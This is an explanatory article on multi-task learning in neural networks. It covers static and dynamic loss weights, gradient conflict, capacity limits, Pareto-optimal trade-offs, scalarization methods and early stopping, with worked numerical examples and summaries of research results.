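# Static and dynamic loss weights for conflicting training objectives, and the risk of overfitting in long training

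## One model trained on several losses

Multi-task learning means training one machine-learning model to do several jobs at once. For example, a neural network in a car's vision system can learn from the same photographs to identify what is ahead and estimate how far away it is. Each job has its own loss, a number that measures the model's error. Engineers usually multiply each loss by a weight, add the results and train the model to reduce the total. Some keep the weights fixed throughout training, while others change them along the way. They must also choose when to stop, because a model trained too long on the same examples can get worse on new ones.

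### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one that takes a single colour photograph of a street and predicts each pixel's class, such as road or car, and its depth, meaning its distance from the camera. Each of these two predictions is an objective, or task.

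A loss measures how badly the network does on one objective. For class labels, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. For depth, a simple choice is the absolute difference between the estimated and true distances, so estimating 12 metres for a car 10 metres away gives a loss of 2. Averaging over pixels and images gives one number per objective.

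The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. A gradient step multiplies each slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter drops by 0.005. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times, using a small random batch of examples for each step. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

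Kendall and colleagues gave their network one shared encoder and separate decoders, often called task-specific heads. The encoder turns the photograph into a compact description of the scene. One decoder turns that description into class labels, and another turns it into depths. Each decoder has only two layers, while the encoder builds on a 101-layer network, so most of the computation serves both objectives. This saves time, which matters in a robot or a car.

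Each decoder receives gradients only from its own loss, class or depth, but the encoder receives gradients from both. This can help because both tasks depend on picking out the objects in the image, as *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai et al., 2024) points out. It can also hurt when the two gradients point in opposing directions (gradient conflict) and a step that lowers one loss raises the other.

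### The weighted sum

The standard way to combine the losses is to add them up after multiplying each by its own loss weight:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

In the street-scene case, L₁ is the class loss and L₂ is the depth loss. The gradient of the total loss is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of L₁ and L₂. Under plain gradient descent, doubling w₂ doubles the depth loss's contribution to every step in the encoder, and doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The balance between the objectives therefore depends only on the ratio w₁/w₂.

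Even when every weight is 1, the balance between losses depends on their units. Measuring depth in millimetres instead of metres turns an average error of 2 into 2,000, which multiplies the depth loss and its gradient by a thousand while the class loss and the task stay the same. Kendall and colleagues noted that the best weights depend on this choice of units. The balance also depends on whether the code sums or averages a loss over the pixels. For an image of 128 by 256 pixels, the sum is 32,768 times as large as the average.

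Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, tested the effect of loss scale in a toy example with two losses whose best possible trade-offs (the Pareto front) they could compute exactly. They multiplied the losses by 10 and 1, and then by 1 and 10. Neither change affects which trade-offs are best, but training with equal weights drifted each time towards the loss with larger values. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports a similar problem in real training, with networks that recover clean signals from degraded measurements. Tasks with small loss values stopped contributing early and then did worse in testing than the same tasks trained alone.

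Kendall and colleagues showed how much the choice of weights matters by training a series of networks on small street images, varying only how the weight was split between class labels and depth. The network that learned depth alone had a depth error of 0.640, in the paper's pixel units. The best split reduced the error to 0.573, but a split that gave depth very little weight raised it to 0.664, worse than training on depth alone. They also found that a single trial often took many days, which makes a thorough search for good weights slow and, with more than a few objectives, close to impossible.

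### Weights that stay fixed and weights that move

Static loss weights are chosen before training and stay fixed throughout. *Co-SemDepth* (2025), a network that labels pixels and estimates depth in aerial images, gives the depth loss a weight of 1 and multiplies the class loss by a single factor that brings the two into the same numerical range. One recipe in the 2025 work on signal recovery sets each weight to 1 divided by the loss that the task reached in an earlier training run. These weights come from measurements, but they are still static because they do not change during the new run. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta et al., 2025) calls the sum with equal or otherwise fixed weights the most popular approach in practice, but warns that it can leave some tasks under-trained.

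A weight schedule changes the loss weights during training according to a plan set before training starts. For example, an engineer might raise the depth weight from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs. The weight follows this plan regardless of how well the model is learning to estimate depth.

Dynamic weights change during training according to measurements such as recent losses, gradients, or performance on data outside the training set. *M2H* (2025), which trains one model to predict pixel labels, depth, surface orientation and object edges, recomputes its four weights from the recent losses. It shifts weight from objectives whose losses are falling fast to those whose losses have barely fallen. A model can also combine dynamic and fixed weights. In a later training phase, *M2H* adds losses that reward agreement between the outputs and gives them a fixed weight of 0.1.

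### Sampling a task more often is also weighting

Every street photograph in the running case can carry both kinds of label, so each step can use both losses. Often the data for different tasks are separate, as in machine translation, where English–French and English–German come from different collections of sentences. Training then usually picks one task at each step. If it picks task i with probability pᵢ and takes a step on that task's loss alone, the average gradient over many picks is

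p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ

which is the gradient of the weighted sum with wᵢ = pᵢ. Picking French three times in four therefore has the same expected effect as giving the two losses weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the losses also carry weights of their own, the effective weight is the product pᵢwᵢ. A team that says it uses no loss weights may have set them anyway, through its mix of data.

*Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (Jean, Firat and Johnson, 2019) reports results for translation models trained on almost 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 1 million English–German ones. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Separate models reached 40.80 on French and 24.90 on German. One model trained on the two languages equally often reached 39.98 and 26.14, better on German but worse on French. Raising the share of French to 75% gave 41.00 and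 26.16, which beat the separate models on both languages.

Reweighting and resampling are equivalent only for the average step. Suppose a group of examples should count for 60% of the loss but makes up only 10% of the sample. Reweighting multiplies that group's loss by 6, which causes rare but very large steps, while resampling picks the group more often and keeps the steps ordinary in size. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) uses these proportions in a one-parameter example with two minima. With reweighting, training that began near the better minimum could leave it. Resampling stayed stable over a wider range of learning rates.

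The effect of a loss weight also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. Jean and colleagues pointed out that if each task has its own copy of Adam, multiplying a task's gradient by ten has no effect, because the divisor also grows tenfold. They scaled the learning rates instead. The length of training matters too, because sampling a task more often repeats its examples more times in the same number of steps, while giving it a larger weight does not.

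### Overfitting and when to stop

A falling loss on the training examples does not prove that the network will do well on a new street. Engineers therefore divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate or the loss weights, and the test set for one final measurement. Grosse explains in the university course notes *Lecture 9* that the last two must be separate because settings chosen on the test set would make the final score look better than it should.

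Training and validation loss both start high. As training proceeds, the training loss falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly, but it keeps falling because the gradient steps reduce it. The validation loss also falls at first, staying slightly higher, then levels off and later rises while the training loss is still falling. From that point the network is overfitting, which means it is learning patterns in the training set that do not hold on new data. The difference between the two losses is the generalization gap.

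Grosse calls such patterns accidental regularities. In his example, every 9 in a set of handwritten digits has, by chance, one pixel switched on that is off in every other digit. A network can classify every training 9 correctly from that pixel alone and then fail on new handwriting. The equivalent in the street scenes might be that every bus in the training set happens to be red.

Early stopping means keeping the model from the point where validation performance was best instead of training to the end. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* gives the textbook recipe, which is to check the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as it rises, and go back to the previous version of the network. But on real curves the error can rise and then fall again. One of Prechelt's validation curves has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best point is epoch 205, but a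 first deep dip at epoch 45 already comes within about 1% of it. Across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, rules that waited longer before stopping improved performance on new data by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, so the figures are a poor guide to modern models, but stopping at the first rise still risks reacting to noise.

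A network with two objectives has two validation losses, and nothing guarantees that they bottom out in the same epoch.

All of this assumes that the validation set resembles the data the model will be used on. When it doesn't, there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs may have to work at night. Grosse gives an arithmetic example that shows why a validation set drawn from the old data can't reveal the problem. A model has two inputs that are identical in every training example. Adding the inputs gives the same predictions as multiplying the first by −8 and the second by 10 before adding, because both rules double the common value. The two rules therefore have the same training loss and the same validation loss. But on a new example with a first input of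 1 and a second input of 0, the first rule predicts 1 and the second predicts −8.

### Where multi-task learning came from

Researchers trained networks on several tasks before the term "multitask learning" existed. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, produced both the phonemes and the stresses that a speech synthesizer needs, though they regarded the two as parts of a single problem. Around 1990, Yaser Abu-Mostafa and others began giving networks "hints", extra training signals that steer them towards known properties of the answer. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1993) introduced the term for training one network on several related tasks at the same time, and *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* (Caruana, 1994) presented the method as an extension of those hints.

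*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the fullest early account of training one model on several losses. In one experiment, a network learned to choose a steering direction from a 32-pixel strip showing a simulated road. Caruana added eight more outputs, such as the position of the road's edges and whether it had one lane or two. The network with all nine outputs made steering errors about 16% smaller than the best network trained on steering alone, using the same images. To check that the extra labels were responsible, Caruana shuffled them at random among the images in the training set, and the advantage disappeared. Caruana mostly used the extra tasks to improve one main task.

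Research on training one model on several losses has dealt with loss weights and overfitting from the start. Caruana's main task in one problem was to rank pneumonia patients by risk. He used a method that compares each patient with similar past cases, and weighted the extra tasks by a fixed factor. The error was lowest when the extra tasks counted about as much as the main one. Caruana also observed that tasks in one network "overtrain" at different times, and recommended saving a separate snapshot of the network when each task performs best. He was testing an algorithm that lowered the learning rate of any task that was ahead of schedule until the others caught up, which resembles later dynamic weighting.

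Both issues have since become harder to settle by trial and error because networks are much larger and there are many more weighting methods. The first is whether the weights should change during training or whether well-chosen fixed weights work just as well. The second is how long to train, since performance on the objectives may peak at different times and the data the model is used on may differ from the training data.

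## How conflicting objectives hold back learning

A network can do worse on an objective when it trains on several together than when it trains on that one alone, which researchers call negative transfer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this on indoor photographs in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*. They trained one network to label pixels, estimate depth, find the orientation of surfaces and detect edges, with all four loss weights set to 1, and compared it with four networks that each learned one task. The shared network did slightly better on pixel labels and depth, but it scored 67.1 on edges, compared with 72.4 for the network trained only on edges, and its error on surface orientation was 6.5% higher.

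Conflicting objectives can hold back learning in three ways. One objective's gradient may be so much larger than the others that it determines nearly every update. The gradients may point in opposing directions. Or the shared part of the network may be too small for all the objectives. Loss weights can change the size of each gradient, but not its direction or the network's capacity.

### Two gradients worked through

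Suppose the encoder in the street-scene network had only two parameters, and at some point in training the class loss had the gradient g₁ = (10, 0) and the depth loss had g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The norm, or length, of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the norms here are 10 and 1.

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries, here 10 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −6. Dividing by both norms gives the cosine similarity, −0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 127 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Two gradients conflict when their cosine similarity is negative.

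With both weights at 1, gradient descent moves the parameters against the sum g₁ + g₂ = (9.4, 0.8). For a small step, each loss falls at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that sum:

- class loss: 10 × 9.4 + 0 × 0.8 = 94, so it falls by 94 per unit of step size
- depth loss: −0.6 × 9.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −5, so it rises by 5

Multiplying the class loss by 0.1 changes the sum to (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8). The same arithmetic gives 4 for the class loss and 0.4 for the depth loss, so both fall. The angle between the gradients is still 127 degrees, so the earlier harm to depth came from that angle combined with a class gradient ten times as long as the depth gradient.

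| Weight on the class loss | Combined gradient | Class loss | Depth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9.4, 0.8) | falls by 94 | rises by 5 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.8) | falls by 4 | falls by 0.4 |
| 0.05 | (−0.1, 0.8) | rises by 1 | falls by 0.7 |

At 0.05 the correction goes too far and the class loss rises. Both losses fall only when the weight is between 0.06 and about 0.167. A fixed weight of 0.1 therefore lowers both losses at this angle as long as the class gradient is between 6 and 16.7 times as long as the depth gradient. If the ratio drifts outside that range during training, one of the losses starts to rise.

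For two objectives, some ratio of weights lowers both losses unless their gradients are exactly opposite. Scaling the gradients to equal length gives such a ratio, because each loss then falls at a rate proportional to 1 plus the cosine of the angle between them, which is positive for any angle below 180 degrees. The gradients are opposite on the Pareto front, where neither loss can improve without the other getting worse. Otherwise, a small step with the right weights would improve both.

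### When opposing gradients do harm

Adding up conflicting gradients is not a mistake in itself. In the example with equal weights, the depth loss rises by 5 but the total falls by 89, and the total is what the training minimizes. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, made this point in a paper that did much to popularize the idea of gradient conflict. They argued that conflict slows learning when three conditions occur together:

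- The gradients point in opposing directions, meaning that their cosine similarity is negative.
- Their norms differ greatly. The measure is 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for equal norms and approaches 0 as they diverge. In the example it is about 0.2.
- The combined loss has high curvature along the step, which means that its slope changes quickly as the parameters move.

Curvature matters because a gradient only describes the slope at the starting point. Suppose both losses in the example have a curvature of 100 along the first parameter, and the network takes a step with equal weights and a learning rate of 0.01. Based on the slopes alone, the class loss should fall by 0.94 and the depth loss should rise by 0.05. But the first parameter moves by 0.094, and the curvature adds about 0.44 to each loss, so the class loss falls by only 0.50 and the depth loss rises by 0.49. The step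 improves one loss at the expense of the other, and their total falls by only about 0.01.

Yu and colleagues illustrated this with a two-parameter problem in which each loss forms a deep, curved valley. The Adam optimizer reached the floor of one valley and stalled before the point where the valleys meet. The researchers then looked for the three conditions in a neural network learning two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. The curvature stayed positive and grew over the first 100 iterations. Until the network began to solve the second task, most steps with conflicting gradients had both a strong conflict and a large difference in gradient norms. The share of such steps then fell.

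This is one pair of tasks, and it shows which conditions accompany slow learning, but not that they cause it. Yu and colleagues give better evidence from a benchmark of ten robot tasks, because they removed the conflicting part of each gradient. The model then mastered all ten tasks, compared with fewer than half under ordinary joint training.

The toy problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, reran a similar two-parameter problem from a later paper, in which training on the plain sum of the losses had got stuck. With the original optimizer and learning rate, Adam at 0.001, training on the plain sum again failed from at least one start to reach the best point within 100,000 steps. With Adam at 0.01, it reached that point from every start within about 9,000 steps. Plain gradient descent did not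 do so at any rate they tried from 0.001 to 10. At least in that problem, a small learning rate caused much of the failure that had seemed to come from conflict.

### Too little room for every objective

A network can also fail at one objective because it has used its capacity on another. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives this a precise form. Treat the encoder's output as a channel that can carry at most C bits of information about the input. Then add up how many bits that output gives about each task's labels. The total cannot exceed C plus the overlap between the labels, which is the amount of information they share. (The technical name for this overlap is total correlation.)

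Suppose the channel carries 10 bits, and labelling pixels and estimating depth each need 8. If the two sets of labels have nothing in common, the tasks need 16 bits together, so at least one must lose information. If they share 6 bits, the tasks need only 10 together, and both might fit. More generally, keeping b bits for each of T unrelated tasks takes a capacity of at least T × b bits, so adding unrelated tasks to an encoder of fixed size must eventually hurt some of them. Loss weights can determine which tasks lose information, but they can't prevent it.

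The theorem does not establish how close real networks are to the limit, so this has to be tested by experiment. In *InterroGate* (2024), researchers cut standard image networks to half and then a quarter of their original width. The narrower the network, the worse joint training did compared with separate training. In *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), interference between tasks fell as the network grew, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

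Making the shared layer larger can also remove the benefit of training tasks together. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows this with simple linear models. If the shared layer has at least as many outputs as there are tasks, each task can have its own output. The tasks then stop interfering, but they also stop helping each other, which matters most for a task with little data.

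A larger network does not always prevent negative transfer, either. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) took the pair of tasks in which one harmed the other most and widened the hidden layer in steps from 32 to 2,048 units. The harm persisted at every width. The paper attributes this to differences between the tasks' data, which a larger network does not remove.

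### Does conflict predict worse performance on new data?

Most accounts of gradient conflict assume that conflict prevents the network from reaching a low training loss, and that the high training loss then makes the network perform worse on new data. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested both assumptions in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*

They used several sets of tasks. One was artificial. They split a collection of small clothing pictures into halves of 25,000, treated one half as the target task, and trained it jointly either with the other half or with the other half under randomly shuffled labels. The correct labels should help and the shuffled ones should hurt. The other sets were more natural:

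- CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, divided into 20 tasks with five classes each, such as telling apart kinds of fish
- CelebA, about 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes
- Cityscapes, street scenes with pixel classes and depth
- GLUE, a group of language tasks

For each set, they tuned the learning rate and batch size, ran three random seeds, and trained the separate and joint models for the same number of steps.

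Final scores alone don't show whether a model learned its training data poorly or learned the wrong things from it. So Mueller and colleagues plotted a task's performance on new data against its training loss after every epoch. If joint training hurt only by leaving the training loss too high, the curves for separate and joint training would overlap, and the joint curve would simply end at a higher training loss.

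The joint models usually finished with a higher training loss, but the curves separated long before then. With the clothing pictures, correct extra labels gave better results than separate training at the same training loss, and shuffled labels gave worse ones. These differences appeared within the first few epochs, while the loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value, and they persisted. In the natural sets, tasks that joint training helped or hurt a lot showed clear differences at losses as high as 1 or 0.1, in some cases a million times the final value.

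Joint training helped some tasks and hurt others within the same network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on the fruit and vegetable task and 5.1 on outdoor scenes, but raised it by 3.5 on fish and 3.9 on large herbivores. Mueller and colleagues tested whether three properties of training that others had linked to good generalization could explain both the gains and the losses. One was sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly. On CIFAR-100, joint training led to sharper solutions for the tasks that gained as well as for those that lost. The other two properties, which describe the size and consistency of gradients, also failed to distinguish the tasks that gained from those that lost.

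They then varied the amount of conflict. They chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each one with randomly chosen partners, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. In every epoch they measured the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the joint gradient. Lower similarity, meaning more conflict, predicted worse optimization on all three training properties, including sharpness. But it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish task, the partners with the lowest similarity gave the highest accuracy.

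That last result comes from only three tasks in one collection of small photographs. The measure of conflict is also imperfect, because the joint gradient includes the target task's own gradient, whose share shrinks as tasks are added. If 20 gradients of equal length were all perpendicular, each would have a similarity of only 0.22 with their sum. A low similarity can therefore result from training on many tasks, even if none of them conflict, and more tasks also bring more images to learn from.

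But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also found that the number of task-gradient pairs with a negative cosine in each epoch did not track performance well. Guo and colleagues found no clear link between the similarity of task gradients and imbalance in their indoor-scene networks, though the gradients' norms did correlate with imbalance.

### Conflict within a single objective

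Gradients can oppose each other even when a network learns only one task. Elich and colleagues compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image with the gradients of one task on two different images, using street scenes, indoor scenes and faces. Opposing directions were about as common in both cases, and on the street scenes the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images. Gradient norms, however, differed more between tasks than between images on every dataset. Elich and colleagues call the comparison coarse because a pair of tasks and a pair of images are different kinds of thing, but it suggests that joint training adds the problem of unequal norms, not that of opposing directions.

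Conflict can be strong even within one objective. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Early in training, the loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. They measured how much of the improvement on some tokens was cancelled by worsening losses on others, on a scale from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation). Around the slowdown, this score rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cuts net progress tenfold. Over the same period, the average size of the change in loss per token fell only by a factor of 1.5.

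The slowdown affected larger models less. It occurred at a loss of 4.05 in the smallest model and 3.16 in the largest, and the largest model also improved faster afterwards. This fits the idea that more capacity reduces the conflict between objectives, although larger models differ in other ways too.

### Measurements in large language models

Conflict between whole tasks seems to be mild when large language models learn from many sources at once. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine similarity between the gradients of different languages seldom dropped below −0.1, and between the kinds of English it was mostly positive. Similarity started high and declined during training. Related languages such as English and German aligned most closely. An algorithm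 that removes conflict did about as well as mixing the sources in each batch, as expected when there is little conflict to remove.

This is consistent with Mircea and colleagues, because a task's gradient averages over many tokens, which cancels out much of the disagreement between them. The averaged gradient is closer to the features that all the text has in common.

Prior training can also make the gradients of different examples agree. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained models to forecast time series. In models that had first learned language, the gradients agreed from the first step and the loss fell immediately. In models that started from random parameters, agreement stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall.

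A positive cosine can still hide some interference. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, yet they pull the second parameter in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports this pattern in real models trained on different wordings of the same tasks. Gradients for the different wordings had consistently positive and fairly high similarity, but still disagreed substantially about the sign of the change for individual parameters. (*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) is about making models less sensitive to how a request is phrased.)

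The cosine between two tasks' gradients also does not always show how related the tasks are. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) examines networks that predict properties of molecules. When every molecule had labels for every task, the gradients' similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with the relationships in the data. As the researchers reduced the overlap between the tasks' molecules, this match broke down because the cosine increasingly reflected differences between the molecules. The same caution applies to languages, because their gradients usually come from different texts. The cosine still shows whether a joint step will hurt one of the languages, but it does not reliably show why.

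Training a model on tasks one after another can harm its skills more than training on them together. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, raised its mathematics score from 82.0% to 84.4% when they used only mathematics problems, but its logic score fell from 31% to 15%. After supervised fine-tuning on all four subjects in turn, its logic score was 9%. Supervised fine-tuning on a mix of the four subjects improved all of the scores, and logic reached 34%.

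Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself, did not show this damage. Trained on mathematics, the model reached 85.6% in that subject and also improved on the other three. Zhu and colleagues found that the parameter changes from different subjects were almost perpendicular under reinforcement learning, with cosines around 0.00001, but overlapped heavily under supervised training. They treat this as a main reason for the difference. But the changes under supervised training were also about 250 times as long, so their length may explain as much of the harm as their direction. The mixed result shows why joint training does less damage. Every subject keeps contributing to the gradient, so the logic examples partly counteract a step that damages logic.

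Gradient conflict describes how the next step will affect the training losses. Together with the gradient norms, it can be used to tell whether one loss is about to rise and, for two objectives, which weights would prevent that. It is a much poorer guide to which objectives will do better on new data, because each objective also benefits from the others' examples, and this benefit can outweigh the interference during training. A weighting method that reduces conflict therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Testing whether it does requires comparing it on held-out data with fixed weights tuned just as carefully.

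## What static weights can and cannot achieve

Static weights are easy to use because training proceeds as if there were a single loss. Whether they are good enough depends on which trade-offs they can reach and how many training runs it takes to find the right weights.

### Pareto-optimal models

If one street-scene network labels pixels better and another estimates depth better, neither is better overall. But a network is a poor choice if another has a lower loss on one objective and no higher loss on the rest. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model beats it in this way, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models.

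Any model that minimizes a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If another model had a lower class loss and no higher depth loss, its weighted sum would be smaller, but the original model already has the smallest possible sum.

This argument fails if a weight is zero. If depth has no weight, another model could estimate depth better and have the same total loss. The guarantee then weakens to weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other model is better on every objective. The argument also assumes that training reaches the minimum, which real training only approximates, and it applies to the training losses, not to performance on new streets.

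### Trade-offs that no weights select

The converse, that every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum, holds if all the losses are convex, though some of the weights may have to be zero. A loss is convex if, along the straight path between any two parameter settings, it never rises above the straight line connecting its values at the two ends. Halfway along the path, for example, the loss is at most the average of the two end values. Squared error in ordinary linear regression is convex, but the losses of neural networks are not.

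Without convexity, the converse can fail. Suppose that a network can reach only three models, A, B and C, with the losses shown here:

| Model | Class loss | Depth loss | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

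C is Pareto-optimal because A has a worse depth loss and B has a worse class loss, but C never has the lowest weighted loss when the weights sum to one. If the class weight is w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A and w for B. These add up to 1, so one of them is always 0.5 or less, while C's is always 0.6.

Raising the class weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the winner from B to A. An engineer who tried many weights would find only these two specialists and might wrongly conclude that the network cannot do both tasks moderately well.

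This could not happen if both losses were convex. The parameters halfway between those of A and B would then give a loss of at most 0.5 on each objective, both lower than C's, so C would not be Pareto-optimal.

### Minimizing the largest loss

The last column of the table shows a way to select C, which is to minimize the larger of the two losses instead of their sum. This is Chebyshev scalarization. Its general form minimizes the largest of the values

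wᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)

where zᵢ is a target slightly below the lowest loss that objective i can reach. With targets of about zero, this selects C whenever the class weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. As Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out, a classical theorem guarantees that every weakly Pareto-optimal model minimizes this quantity for some choice of weights, even when the losses are not convex.

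The drawback of minimizing the largest weighted loss is slow training. At each step, only the objective with that loss contributes a gradient, so training can zigzag as the largest loss shifts from one objective to another. For convex losses, getting ten times closer to the minimum can take a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for a smooth function.

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, μ log Σ exp(wᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)/μ), in which every objective contributes and those with larger weighted losses contribute more. A larger μ gives more smoothing. In the example with equal weights, C has the lower score at μ = 0.1, with 0.37 against 0.50 for the specialists. At μ = 1, C scores 0.99 and the specialists 0.97, so the specialists are again preferred. Lin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the smooth version can reach the whole front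 if μ is small enough.

They tested it on indoor photographs with three objectives, measuring the average change in performance compared with separate networks. Plain Chebyshev scalarization was 5.7% worse, equal weights were 0.9% better and the smooth version was 8.5% better. But equal weights are a weak baseline. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared the smooth method on the same dataset with static weights chosen from 20 trials. The static weights gained 6.7% and the smooth method only 0.3%. A method that can reach every trade-off in theory may still not find a good one in a training run.

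### Linear models with a narrow shared layer

The three-model example is artificial, but the same failure occurs in a simple class of real models. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks trained with squared error. A shared layer turns each input into q numbers, and each of k tasks predicts its label by multiplying those numbers by its own coefficients and adding the results. If q is at least k, the tasks do not interfere, as in the linear models described earlier, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared numbers.

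Suppose three tasks share a layer that outputs only one number. Each task can multiply that number by a positive or negative coefficient, and each pattern of signs gives a curved surface of reachable losses. Reversing all the signs gives the same surface, so there are four distinct surfaces for three tasks and 2^(k−1) for k tasks.

The Pareto front can cross several of these surfaces and fold where they meet. A model on the fold may perform about equally well on all three tasks. It can minimize a weighted sum only if, for some choice of weights, no movement along any of the surfaces that meet there lowers the sum. If the surfaces meet at an angle, no such weights exist. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement. Unlike gradient conflict, it is about the slopes of neighbouring surfaces where they meet.

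Hu and colleagues also worked out when static weights can reach the whole front. If the shared layer outputs one number, they can do so when the signs of some tasks' best possible linear predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under two technical assumptions about the front's shape, this condition is also necessary.

Three tasks can easily fail the condition. Suppose task 2 is positively correlated with tasks 1 and 3, but tasks 1 and 3 are negatively correlated with each other. Reversing one task's sign flips the signs of two of the three correlations, so the number of negative correlations stays odd and never reaches zero. If the predictions are random, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially as tasks are added.

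They checked the theory on data from a robot arm, predicting three of its seven torques through a single shared number. They fitted 100,000 models with randomly chosen loss weights. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the model does well on only one or two torques, leaving a large central area empty. Two algorithms that recompute the weights from the gradients at every step found solutions in that area.

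Passing three tasks through one shared number is an extreme case. The theory covers only linear models in which all tasks use the same inputs and the model passes them through either one shared number or one fewer than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues expect the cases in between to behave similarly but did not prove this.

They also suggest getting around the problem by training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. Flipping a coin between A and B gives an average loss of 0.5 on each task, which is better than C. But this requires storing two networks, and in a car every photograph would get either poor labels or poor depth estimates.

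### Why large networks seldom show the problem

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) acknowledges that static weights can miss parts of a non-convex Pareto front but reports that this was not a problem in practice. One likely reason is network capacity. Hu and colleagues note that the front shrinks to a single point in wide enough non-linear networks, so static weights cannot miss any part of it.

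Another reason is that the failure is hard to detect. In a toy problem, researchers can calculate the whole front and notice a gap, but they cannot do this for a large network. If no weights produce a balanced model, they cannot tell whether the weighting method has failed or the network cannot be balanced at all, so a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Stronger evidence comes from comparisons with algorithms that are not tied to fixed weights, which often fail to beat well-tuned static weights, as in a large sweep by Xin and colleagues (2022). Hu and colleagues accept that result and say their field still needs a theory to explain it.

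### The cost of finding good weights

Tuning the weights usually means training many networks. Only the ratios between weights matter, so there is one fewer number to choose than there are objectives. A grid search with ten values for each number takes 10 runs for two objectives, 100 for three and 10 million for eight. Even a short search can take months. Yang and colleagues trained a network on a large driving dataset for 156 hours per run, so 20 runs one after another would take 130 days.

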